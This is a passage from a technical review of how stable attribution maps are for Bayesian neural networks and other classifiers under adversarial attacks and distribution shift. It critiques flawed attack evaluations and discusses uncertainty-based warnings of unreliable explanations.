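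The mean of a Gaussian process at $x$ is a weighted sum of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs $x_i$. If the kernel has the form $g(x\cdot x_i)$, its derivative in a direction $v$ is $g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)$. When $v$ is perpendicular to the subspace that contains every $x_i$, $v\cdot x_i=0$, so every term in the derivative of the mean is zero. If the data lie on a curved manifold, a direction perpendicular to the surface at one point may not be perpendicular to all the data, so Bortolussi and colleagues expect the derivative to be only approximately zero.

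They checked the result on data along a diagonal line in two dimensions. With 512 hidden units, the average gradient perpendicular to the line was 0.013 to 0.048 for BNNs sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), depending on the assumed noise, and 0.123 for an ordinary network. The gradients along the line were much more similar, at 1.2 to 1.3 for the BNNs and 1.5 for the ordinary network.

### What the theorem leaves open

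The perpendicular gradients vanish only on average, so individual networks can still have large ones. In the three-network example, the perpendicular gradients have a standard deviation of about 2.9. If we drew 10 networks at random from these three types, their average perpendicular gradient would typically differ from zero by 0.93, almost as much as the true gradient of 1. With 100 draws, the typical error would be 0.29.

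The theorem also describes points on the manifold, but an attack usually moves the image off it. The change in the map then depends on the model's curvature, as it does in the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also derives this link. A zero gradient at one point does not limit that curvature.

Suppose we add $20x_2^2$ to the output of all three invented networks. Nothing changes on the manifold, where $x_2=0$, so the perpendicular gradients still cancel there. When the attacker raises the second pixel to 0.1, the average output increases by only 0.2. But the average gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1, 4), so the second pixel now ranks first in the average map.

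Carbone and colleagues extend the theorem to LRP by treating a map as a gradient at a neutral reference image on the manifold, multiplied by the input's distance from that reference. But the LRP rules in their experiments use the network's activations for the image being explained, which an attack moves off the manifold. The theorem therefore offers a plausible reason for stability but does not guarantee that a map stays close to the original after an attack.

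### The experiments on explanations

Carbone and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and attacked 500 test images from each data set. The FGSM and PGD attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.2. They compared each BNN with an ordinary network of the same design and with an adversarially trained one, which learns from attacked images as well as clean ones. They sampled the BNNs' weights by HMC or variational inference and averaged the maps of 10, 50 or 100 networks. They tested three LRP rules.

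On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, far more of the top pixels survived for the BNNs than for the ordinary networks. The BNNs also did better than adversarially trained networks, whose maps remained fragile. The advantage extended to maps of the networks' internal layers.

On CIFAR-10, the improvement was modest. Carbone and colleagues suggest that the theorem's conditions probably do not hold there, because the images are more complex and the data set is relatively small. They did not try larger data sets such as ImageNet because of the computation required.

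The paper reports a narrower set of tests for direct attacks on explanations: the top-k and beta attacks on MNIST and the target-region attack on Fashion-MNIST, but none on CIFAR-10. The BNNs' maps were again more stable.

Carbone and colleagues also asked whether the maps were stable only because the predictions were. For ordinary networks, the maps changed even when the class probabilities hardly did. For BNNs, the size of the change in the map correlated strongly with the size of the change in the probabilities. They take this to suggest that successful attacks on a BNN follow real changes in the true function along the data manifold.

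### What went wrong in the tests of predictions

The idea that BNNs resist attacks came from work on predictions, including *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020), an earlier paper led by Carbone. Feng and colleagues examined its code, corrected the attacks and reran them on MNIST. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the BNN still classified correctly.

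| How the weights were sampled | Attack | Reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | PGD, 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | PGD, 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Without an attack, the same BNNs classified 96% to 97% of images correctly. Feng and colleagues traced the difference to three problems.

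First, the original code averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses. A BNN's prediction is an average of probabilities, so an attacker should use the gradient of the loss of that average. If network $i$ gives the correct class a probability $p_i$ and has loss $L_i=-\ln p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average probability, then

$$\nabla_x(-\ln\bar p)=\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla_x L_i .$$

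The correct attack gives more weight to networks that are still right than averaging the gradients does. Suppose there are two classes, and two networks assign the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The average is 0.55, so the BNN is correct. The gradient of each network's loss is proportional to $1-p_i$, which is 0.1 for the first network and 0.8 for the second. Averaging the gradients therefore gives eight times as much weight to the network that is already wrong. The correct attack weights each gradient by $p_i$, which reduces the ratio to 0.16 to 0.09, or less than two.

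Second, the code applied softmax twice. Softmax turns a network's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. BNN code usually applies it before averaging the networks' outputs, but standard attack software is written for logits and applies softmax again. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and each probability of 0 into 0.085. This flattens the loss, which weakens the attack.

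Third, large logits caused numerical overflow. When one logit is far above the others, the computer rounds the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. The gradient then becomes zero, which leaves the attack no direction to follow even when harmful changes exist. This happened for a large share of the images. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while searching for each attack, then tested the resulting image on the original network.

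They also trained their own BNNs, using four inference methods. Every method had a robust accuracy below 7% on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 under 40-step PGD with the standard limit for each data set, about the same as ordinary networks. They found no marked advantage for BNNs under smaller changes either. Their HMC tests used a network of only about 100,000 parameters, so the robustness of larger networks sampled by HMC remains open.

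### Attacks on the uncertainty

A BNN could still be useful if its uncertainty rose under attack, because the user could then reject the prediction. Feng and colleagues tested this on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. Like Detavernier and De Bock, they rejected the least certain predictions first and averaged the accuracy of the rest. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that rejected the clean images first 12.5%.

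Their strongest attack, PGD+, uses 40 steps to make the prediction wrong and another 40 to lower the uncertainty. In a separate test of data shift, they mixed MNIST digits with Fashion-MNIST clothing images and altered only the clothing images, to make the BNN confident about them.

| Inference method (MNIST) | Attacked images, PGD+ | Shifted images, no attack | Shifted images, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
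| HMC | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| Variational, over weights | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| Variational, over functions | 17.5% | 84.1% | 15.5% |

Shift detection worked well without an attack, but every method did worse than random under attack. In detecting attacked images, HMC scored 60.2% on MNIST, somewhat better than random, and 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST. Feng and colleagues conclude that detection of attacked images also failed completely, which is too strong for HMC on MNIST.

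Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, give a general method for such attacks. The attacker picks a target $G^*$ for any average under the posterior predictive distribution, such as the expected outcome, and searches for the nearby input that comes closest to it:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\ \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[g(x',y)\mid x',\mathcal D]-G^*\big\|^2 .$$

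A second version steers the whole predictive distribution towards a chosen shape. On MNIST, a change with a total length of 0.5 over all pixels raised a small BNN's uncertainty about digits so much that the network could barely tell them from unfamiliar images of letters. Making the BNN confident about the letters was harder. In a wine-quality example, changing the declared chemical measurements raised the predicted probability of a score above 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9.

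Other recent results differ on whether attacks raise or lower a model's uncertainty. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that FGSM and PGD attacks on a face classifier sharply raised its uncertainty, as measured by Monte Carlo dropout, and recommends using this measure as a warning signal. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, lowered its uncertainty on most of 16 data sets and produced confident mistakes. A rise in uncertainty under a standard attack is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker who knows about the warning signal can try to keep uncertainty low.

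These papers attacked uncertainty about predictions, not the spread of an explanation distribution such as Chen and colleagues build from sampled networks.

### How much of the claim about explanations survives

Feng and colleagues did not test explanations. They explicitly accept the theoretical analysis of the infinite limit, but argue that it does not seem to account for the robustness reported in finite networks. They examined the code for the 2020 paper on predictions, so their results do not show that the code for the explanation study has the same errors.

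In their explanation study, however, Carbone and colleagues define FGSM for a BNN as a step along the sign of the averaged loss gradients, which is the weaker attack that Feng and colleagues criticise. The ordinary network has only one gradient, so it faces the full-strength attack. Some of the BNN's advantage under FGSM and PGD may therefore come from facing a weaker attack.

Numerical overflow would distort the comparison even more. If every gradient is zero, FGSM returns the original image, so the top pixels and the probabilities stay the same. If the attack failed this way on some images and worked on others, stable maps would correlate positively with stable predictions. Carbone and colleagues' correlation may be real, but a faulty attack could also produce it.

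The direct attacks on maps are better evidence because averaging the networks' gradients does not weaken them. The top-k attack minimises the total relevance of a fixed set of pixels. That total is linear in the map, so the average of the networks' gradients is exactly the gradient for the average map. The same holds for the target-region attack. Neither attack needs the classification loss, so a double softmax is also less of a concern.

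But the direct attacks may have been weak for other reasons. Each ran for only ten steps, and the paper doesn't mention repeating them from other starting points. The top-k and target-region attacks used a step size of 0.5, although FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by at most 0.2. If the same limit applied, each step would have pushed every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of the permitted range, so the attacks could not have made finer adjustments.

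Later tests of predictions are also inconclusive. Bortolussi and colleagues report that an HMC-sampled BNN withstood PGD on 86% of MNIST images, compared with 33% for an ordinary network. They again averaged the loss gradients, and used 15 steps and a smaller limit of 0.1. They also found BNNs more robust to ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying the model. ZOO depends less on the model's own gradients, but it can still fail if rounding makes the outputs constant.

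Averaging many networks probably makes maps somewhat more stable on simple images, but the evidence does not show that the maps withstand a determined attacker.

### What a decisive test would need

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct retest of Carbone and colleagues' results. Such a test should attack the average map while keeping the BNN's average prediction unchanged, apply softmax only once, and check that the gradients do not vanish. Feng and colleagues also recommend increasing the permitted change to the image to see whether the attack eventually succeeds. If a map stays the same even when the attacker can alter the image freely, the attack is probably flawed.

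*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (November 2026) provides a useful template for adversarial testing. Its attack maximises the difference between the original and attacked attribution maps from several starting points, then shrinks any change to the input that alters the predicted class. The attack gets usable gradients from a smoothed version of the network, but the final scores come from the original network. By this measure, the paper's own attribution method was on average about 90 times as stable as the next best method. The comparison did not address whether a Bayesian average would be as stable.

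Carbone and colleagues compared an average of up to 100 networks with single networks, so they could not separate the benefit of a posterior from the benefit of averaging. A fairer test would include an ordinary ensemble of the same size. It could also include networks trained on resampled data, which Bortolussi and colleagues predict will not gain the same protection. They argue that resampling varies the networks along the data manifold but not in the perpendicular directions that have to cancel.

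The adversarially trained baseline should also be trained against attacks on explanations. Carbone and colleagues' comparison used training against attacks on predictions alone, which does not directly optimize for stable saliency maps. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trained networks to keep their maps stable under attack, which made the maps much more robust with little effect on accuracy.

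A Bayesian defence could also model the attack itself. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) treats the attacker's change to the input as an unknown with a probability distribution. The method either infers the clean input when a suspicious one arrives or trains the BNN on a distribution of possible attacks. It was designed to protect predictions, so its effect on explanations would need to be tested separately.

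Finally, a test should report the spread of the sampled maps as well as their average, to show whether the user would get any warning. Even if a strong attack fails, a better one might succeed. Ruling that out would require a guarantee that covers every change within a given radius.

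## Attribution maps on images unlike the training data

Explanations can also fail on images that no attacker has altered. A classifier trained on photographs of birds may be given a new species, a noisy picture or an object that is not a bird. In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (December 2025), Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan found that existing explanation methods scored much worse on such shifted images, and tried to improve the attribution maps with an uncertainty estimate inspired by Bayesian methods.

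### Choosing regions and scoring the choice

The methods in their study explain a prediction by choosing a small set of image regions. A program divides the image into squares or superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It first picks the region that gives the highest score $F$, then repeatedly adds whichever region raises $F$ most. The order of selection is the attribution, with the first region ranked as the most important.

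Two tests measure whether the ranking is faithful. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image, adds the regions in order of importance and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The insertion score is the area under the resulting probability curve, so a high score means the top regions are enough for the prediction. The deletion test removes the regions from the full image in the same order. A low deletion score means the probability drops sharply without the top regions.

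Suppose a bird photograph has four regions. Inserting the beak raises the probability from 0 to 0.6, the wing raises it to 0.8, a branch raises it to 0.9, and the sky adds nothing. The insertion score for this ranking is 0.69. If inserting the regions in the opposite order gives probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the score is only 0.21. Deleting the regions in the better order, beak first, passes through these same images, so that ranking's deletion score is also 0.21.

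Both scores depend on the model's confidence as well as on the ranking. If the photograph is unusual and every probability is half as large, the same ranking gets an insertion score of 0.34 and a deletion score of 0.11. The insertion score looks worse and the deletion score looks better, although the explanation is the same.

### How far the scores fell

Gupta and colleagues paired CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled by species, with three kinds of shifted data. The first is North American Birds, a related collection with 555 species. The second is a set of 50 categories of non-animal objects from CIFAR-100. The third is a set of CUB photographs with added noise and geometric distortions.

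They report that the scores of existing methods fell by up to 40% on shifted images, but some of their results show much larger falls. The grid version of SMDL, an earlier region-selection method, had an insertion score of 0.683 on CUB and 0.410 on North American Birds, a fall of 40%. On the CIFAR-100 objects, it scored 0.130, a fall of 81%. The score of HSIC, which ranks regions by the statistical dependence between them and the output, fell by 85%, from 0.684 to 0.105.

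The deletion scores mostly improved. For SMDL with superpixels, the score fell from 0.027 on CUB to 0.017 on North American Birds and 0.018 on the distorted photographs. Lower confidence would reduce both insertion and deletion scores even if the rankings were equally good, so the falls in insertion do not show how much the explanations got worse.

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, reduced this problem by scaling the output for the correct class to 1. They used Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps at four locations, and tested each model on a location it had not seen in training. The average insertion score of an ordinary model's maps fell 25%, from 0.778 on familiar locations to 0.584 on new ones. Because the outputs were rescaled, this fall is better evidence that the maps themselves deteriorate.

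### Turning weight noise into a confidence score

Gupta and colleagues kept most of SMDL's score and replaced one part. For a set of regions $S$, their score is

$$F(S)=m_1\,C(S)+m_2\,V(S)+m_3\,A(S)+m_4\,J(S).$$

The effectiveness term $V$ discourages regions that repeat each other. The consistency term $A$ rewards regions whose features match the class, and the collaboration term $J$ measures how much the regions matter together. The weights $m_1$ to $m_4$ set how much each term counts. The confidence term $C$ is new, and the program calculates it in four steps without retraining the model.

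It first adds random noise to the weights $\theta_\ell$ of each layer $\ell$:

$$\tilde\theta_\ell=\theta_\ell+\alpha\,\sigma_\ell\,u(x)\,\epsilon_\ell,\qquad \epsilon_\ell\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

$$u(x)=1+\beta\tanh\!\big(\gamma(\lVert\phi_\ell(x)-\bar\phi\rVert-\rho_0)\big).$$

Here $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, so layers with more widely spread weights get more noise. The factor $u(x)$ depends on how far the image's internal features $\phi_\ell(x)$ are from the average features of the training images, $\bar\phi$. It is 1 at the median training distance, $\rho_0$, rises towards $1+\beta$ for images farther away, and falls below 1 for those closer in. The user chooses the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

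The program then runs the noisy model and measures how sensitive the output $\hat y$ is to each layer's activations $a_k$. It repeats this $T$ times with fresh noise and averages the results into a descriptor with one number per layer:

$$d=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\eta_1^{(t)},\dots,\eta_K^{(t)}\big],\qquad \eta_k^{(t)}=\big\lVert\nabla_{a_k}\hat y^{(t)}\big\rVert_2 .$$

The third step compares this descriptor with those of the training data, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

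$$s=\sqrt{(d-\mu)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(d-\mu)} .$$

This is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a difference is relative to the normal variation. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. The program rescales the distances in a batch to run from 0 to 1, then subtracts each one from 1 to get $C$.

For example, take a model with two layers whose training descriptors average (2, 1), with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1 and no correlation. If we ignore $\lambda$, the three candidates below have these scores:

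| Candidate | Descriptor | Distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | (2.5, 1.1) | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Wing | (3.0, 1.0) | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| Branch | (2.0, 1.4) | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The branch is the most unusual, although its descriptor has moved less in absolute terms than the wing's, because the second layer rarely varies.

Gupta and colleagues justify the greedy selection with a classic theorem. If adding a region never lowers $F$, and each region adds less the more regions are already chosen, the greedy choice achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. They state that their scores meet both conditions. However, an extra region can make the descriptor more unusual and lower the confidence term, so the guarantee holds only if the other terms outweigh any such drop.

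### Gains on birds and on object detection

They also tested the confidence term on object detection by adding it to Visual Precision Search, an existing region-selection method for detectors. The detector was GroundingDINO, which finds objects described in words. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the shifted data were distorted COCO images, CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist's species photographs. The table shows both scores before and after adding the confidence term, with superpixels from the SLICO algorithm.

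| Images | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.725 → 0.737 | 0.027 → 0.027 |
| North American Birds | 0.523 → 0.556 | 0.017 → 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 0.311 → 0.349 | 0.026 → 0.026 |
| Distorted CUB | 0.368 → 0.380 | 0.018 → 0.017 |
| COCO, detection | 0.351 → 0.373 | 0.073 → 0.126 |
| CIFAR-100, detection | 0.086 → 0.124 | 0.028 → 0.105 |
| iNaturalist, detection | 0.095 → 0.103 | 0.035 → 0.058 |
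| Distorted COCO, detection | 0.044 → 0.088 | 0.030 → 0.026 |

Each comparison uses the same model and images for both scores, so differences in confidence between data sets do not distort it. For classification, the insertion score rose by 2% on CUB and by 3% to 12% on the shifted sets. With SEEDS, another superpixel algorithm, it rose by 5% on CUB and by 3% to 14% on the shifted sets.

With SLICO superpixels, Gupta and colleagues' method reduced the insertion gap between CUB and North American Birds from 0.202 to 0.182 and did not reduce the gap for distorted photographs, although they conclude that it significantly closes the robustness gap. Replacing the grid with SLICO superpixels mattered more than adding the uncertainty term. It raised SMDL's score on the CIFAR-100 objects from 0.130 to 0.311, and the uncertainty term added another 0.038.

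On detection, the insertion score doubled for distorted COCO images, but deletion got worse in seven of the eight comparisons across the two superpixel algorithms. This may be because objects contain redundant evidence. If a model can detect a bird from either its head or its wings, a map that ranks the head first does well on insertion but poorly on deletion, because the model can still detect the bird from its wings after the head is deleted.

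The paper has no ablation that removes parts of the confidence term one at a time, so it is unclear whether the gains depend on the weight noise, the adjustment for distance from the training data, or only the Mahalanobis distance. Gupta and colleagues also did not compare their method with *Less is More* (2025), a newer region-selection method that is 1.6 times as fast as plain greedy search. *Less is More* reports average improvements of 36.3% in insertion and 39.6% in deletion, but these are relative to other baselines and do not show which of the two methods is better.

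### Why the noise is not a posterior

Gupta and colleagues describe the noisy models as simulating epistemic uncertainty. A posterior would give more noise to weights that the training data constrain less. In the noisy models, however, two weights in the same layer get equally large noise, even if changing one would ruin the model's accuracy and changing the other would have no effect.

The noise also depends on the image being explained, and it grows as the image becomes less like the training data. A posterior over weights is the same for every test image, so it could not produce this effect. The results are therefore not draws from a distribution over explanations, as those of Bykov and colleagues are, though the adjustment may still help detect unfamiliar inputs.

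Averaging then discards much of the variation between the noisy models. A region with gradient norms of 1, 3, 1 and 3 over four passes has the same average, 2, as a region with a norm of 2 every time. Gupta and colleagues say their method penalises regions whose gradients fluctuate, but the descriptor does not record the spread of the norms.

Rescaling removes the overall level of uncertainty too. If we add 40 to all three distances in the example above, the confidence scores are still 1.00, 0.77 and 0.00. In every batch, the least unusual candidate gets full confidence, even if all the candidates are far from anything in the training data. The score can help a user rank regions, but not detect that the whole explanation is doubtful.

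The paper says that the method yields calibrated uncertainty on distorted images, but it does not test whether regions or maps with low confidence are in fact less faithful. A better insertion score does not establish calibration, because a term can improve the ranking without measuring uncertainty correctly. Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2025), in *REPEAT*, tested an uncertainty estimate more directly. They ran a randomised explainer many times, treated each pixel as important or unimportant in each run, and used the results to estimate both each pixel's importance and the certainty of that estimate. Their certainty estimates were better than those of earlier methods at detecting images from outside the training distribution.

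### Fitting a surrogate to the worst shift

Work on explanations under shift began with surrogates for tabular data. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with two features that always have the same value in the training data. The model predicts "yes" when the second feature is positive, while the surrogate predicts "yes" when the first is positive. The surrogate matches the model's prediction on every training input, which gives it perfect fidelity, but it attributes the predictions to the wrong feature. If the features become independent and each is positive half the time, fidelity falls to 50%.

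Their method, ROPE, fits a surrogate $E$ to the model $B$ on the worst inputs near each training example:

$$\hat E=\arg\min_E\ \mathbb E_{p(x)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(E(x+\delta),B(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The loss $\ell$ measures disagreement between the surrogate and the model. The set $\Delta$ limits both the change to each feature and the total change, which favours changing only a few features. In the example, raising only the first feature exposes the faulty surrogate, because the surrogate's output changes and the model's does not. Lakkaraju and colleagues proved that if the expected loss, measured as an absolute difference, is at most $\epsilon$, the surrogate reproduces the effect of a permitted change to any one feature to within $2\epsilon$ on average.

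ROPE was tested on a neural network's predictions, with surrogates built on data from one population and evaluated on data from another. The bail data came from two US states and the school data from two districts. The table shows the surrogates' fidelity.

| Surrogate | Bail, same state | Bail, other state | School, same district | School, other district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
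| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| ROPE, one logistic model | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

ROPE with several rule sets was the most faithful before and after the shift. The single logistic model lost almost no fidelity, but mainly because it was already a poor surrogate. In simulations that changed the correlations between features, ROPE's explanations lost less than 10% of their fidelity.

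In another experiment, the model being explained was a logistic regression, so the correct explanation was known. Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted the surrogates on shifted data and measured how far their coefficients were from those of the original model. The distance was 2.69 for ROPE's single logistic model, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME.

ROPE requires a limit on the size of the shifts, but not their probabilities. The user therefore doesn't have to choose a prior over future populations, but still has to guess how large the shift might be. If the shift exceeds the limit, the explanation can fail.

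### Training the model to have consistent explanations

Li and colleagues changed the model instead of the explainer. Their training method takes two images, $x$ and $x'$, with the same label but from different sources, such as two camera traps. It blends them into $\tau x+(1-\tau)x'$ and compares the blend's map with the same blend of the two original maps. With $g$ as the attribution method, training penalises the distance

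$$\mathcal D\big[g(\tau x+(1-\tau)x'),\ \tau g(x)+(1-\tau)g(x')\big].$$

A map that spreads relevance evenly over every image would satisfy this constraint but be uninformative. They therefore added a second penalty, on the total size of the attributions, which favours maps that highlight few pixels.

On new camera-trap locations, the method raised the average insertion score from 0.584 to 0.644 and accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0%. The gains were smaller on VLCS, a combination of four photograph collections, where the average insertion score rose from 0.819 to 0.840 and accuracy from 77.5% to 79.5%.

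An ablation shows that consistency can rise while faithfulness falls. On one VLCS collection, inconsistency on shifted images was measured relative to an ordinary model.

| Training | Inconsistency | Insertion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.758 | 74.6% |
| Consistency penalty only | 0.91 | 0.756 | 78.1% |
| Size penalty only | 0.36 | 0.698 | 71.2% |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.772 | 80.2% |

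The model trained with only the size penalty had by far the most consistent maps, but the lowest insertion score and accuracy. The penalty shrinks every attribution towards zero, which makes maps more alike whatever the model relies on.

### ERI-D: comparing average attributions

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a score for reliability under shift, called ERI-D. Let $P$ and $P'$ be the populations before and after the shift, and $E(x)$ the attribution for input $x$. The score compares the average attributions:

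$$\text{ERI-D}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta_D},\qquad \Delta_D=d\big(\mathbb E_{x\sim P}[E(x)],\ \mathbb E_{x\sim P'}[E(x)]\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance between attributions. A score of 1 means that the averages are identical. If a change in the input never changes the attribution by more than $L$ times as much, then $\Delta_D\le L\,W_1(P,P')$, where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the populations. A small shift can then cause only a small change in the average. The bound does not cover explanations that jump.

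Average attributions can change even when individual explanations don't. In the additive credit model, $5a+2b$, gradient × input gives an applicant a debt attribution of 5 with high debt and 0 without. If a recession raises the share of applicants with high debt from 20% to 60%, the average rises from 1 to 3. If nothing else changes, $\Delta_D$ is 2 and ERI-D is 0.33, although each applicant's explanation is the same as before.

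SHAP with an updated reference population gives the opposite result. Every applicant's debt score changes, and the score of an applicant with high debt falls from 4 to 2, as in the earlier recession example. But SHAP values measure differences from the population average, so for this model they average to zero in both populations, and ERI-D is a perfect 1.

The paper's main benchmark covers noise, redundant features, time and model updates, but not ERI-D. Its results on time series suggest that any of these scores should be paired with a separate measure of usefulness. For each explanation, the researchers trained a linear model on the highest-ranked features. Gradient × input had a temporal reliability of only 0.21, but its features explained 87% of the variation in the outcome. A constant explanation had perfect temporal reliability, but its features explained none of the variation.

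### When an explanation ought to change

A faithful attribution map highlights whatever led the model to its prediction. Gupta and colleagues write that a model that predicts "cat" should highlight features such as ears and whiskers even when the image shows a dog. But if the model responded to a sofa in the background, a faithful map has to highlight the sofa. A map that highlighted only the ears would look more reliable but would hide the mistake.

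The same applies to Li and colleagues' camera-trap photographs, where maps for new locations often highlighted tree branches. If the model was using the branches, the maps were correct and the fault was in the model, although Li and colleagues call the explanations unreliable. In that case, the right remedy is to change the model, as their training method does, because smoothing the maps would only hide its reliance on the branches.

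They also tested models that predict how much land is urban in different parts of the world, comparing the attributions with those of a model that experts had checked. For an ordinary model, the similarity fell from 0.54 on familiar regions to −0.11 on new ones, while their training method kept it at 0.47 on new regions. This comparison shows whether the model's reasoning agrees with the science, but low similarity could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it accurately reflects bad reasoning.

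A map may also need to change when the model's reasoning has not. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' example, the model uses the second feature before and after the shift, but the explanation attributed its output to the first. The shift revealed this error without causing it, and keeping the explanation stable would preserve it.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* requires explanations to be stable only under small, non-adversarial shifts. For time series, it allows an explanation to change abruptly when the underlying system changes, as when electricity demand enters a new regime. This limit is sensible, but a user who sees only the attributions may not know whether the system has changed.

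When an image is distorted, we can check directly whether its attribution map should have changed, because each region in the distorted copy corresponds to one in the original. We run the insertion test on the copy twice, once with the original image's ranking of regions and once with the copy's. If the copy's ranking scores much higher, the model probably relies on different regions, and the map should have changed. If the original ranking scores as well or better, the change was unnecessary or harmful.

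A photograph of a new species has no original ranking to reuse. Researchers can instead plant a feature they know the model relies on, as Zhao and colleagues did with backdoors when testing BayLIME, and check whether the map still highlights it on shifted images.

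## Using a model's own uncertainty to predict which explanations will fail

Insertion tests, reruns and attacks can reveal an unreliable explanation only after someone has computed it, and they often take more computation than the explanation did. In March 2026, Mikriukov and colleagues tested whether a model's epistemic uncertainty about a prediction could serve as a warning. This uncertainty takes less computation than those checks, and a program can calculate it before computing any explanation.

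### Measuring uncertainty and stability

They measure epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the predictions within an ensemble:

$$\mathcal U(x)=\mathrm{Var}_m\big[f_m(y=k\mid x)\big],$$

where $f_m$ is the probability that ensemble member $m$ gives to class $k$. Suppose four trees in a random forest put an applicant's risk of default at 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. If all four trees say 0.5, the average is the same but the variance is zero, because the trees agree that the outcome is a toss-up.

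A random forest provides this variance as a by-product of its prediction. For a neural network, Mikriukov and colleagues estimated it from 50 passes with Monte Carlo dropout, and for logistic regression, from 20 models fitted to resampled data. Their other two models, LightGBM and CatBoost, use gradient boosting and have no variance estimate that takes little computation, so they used the variance from a separate random forest.

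To measure stability, they ranked the features by the absolute size of their scores before and after a change to the input, and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{d(d-1)/2} .$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $C$ is the number of feature pairs that stay in the same order, and $D$ is the number that swap. Seven features make 21 pairs, so if three pairs swap, $\tau=(18-3)/21=0.71$.

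### Correlations across noise levels

The four tabular data sets covered wine quality, dry beans, rice grains and *E. coli* proteins, and ranged from 336 to 13,611 records. Mikriukov and colleagues altered the inputs by adding random noise, replacing values with medians as if they were missing, or shuffling some features between records. They applied each alteration at seven strengths and averaged $\tau$ and the uncertainty over up to 100 inputs at each strength. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two averages across the seven strengths.

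In nearly every combination of data set, model and explainer, the correlation was below −0.6, the study's threshold for a strong negative association. It was generally stronger for SHAP than for LIME. The correlation was weaker on the *E. coli* data, and it often missed the threshold when features were shuffled. The shuffling result matters for data shift because shuffling breaks the relationships between features while leaving each feature's own distribution unchanged, much like the shifts under which LIME and SHAP failed in Lakkaraju and colleagues' simulations.

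In a test on photographs of tomato leaves, the correlation was exactly −1 for both integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. This is less impressive than it sounds. Noise raises uncertainty and disturbs explanations, so the two averages will move in opposite directions even if uncertainty says nothing about which inputs have fragile explanations. Here is an invented case with two applicants:

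| Noise | Uncertainty, A | $\tau$, A | Uncertainty, B | $\tau$, B | Average uncertainty | Average $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.65 |
| High | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.045 | 0.55 |

The correlation between the averages is −1, but at every noise level the applicant with the higher uncertainty has the more stable explanation. A rule that withheld the more uncertain explanation would therefore withhold the more stable one.

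### Low, medium and high uncertainty

In a second experiment, Mikriukov and colleagues sorted the test inputs from the wine, bean and rice data sets into thirds by a random forest's uncertainty. They drew 50 inputs from each third and added weak random noise ten times at each of three strengths. On every data set and at every noise strength, SHAP explanations were most stable for the low-uncertainty third, slightly less stable for the middle third and much less stable for the high-uncertainty third.

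This is the best evidence for their claim, because they added the same noise to all three groups and measured the uncertainty beforehand. The evidence covers only one type of model, one explainer and one kind of perturbation.

### Results under attack

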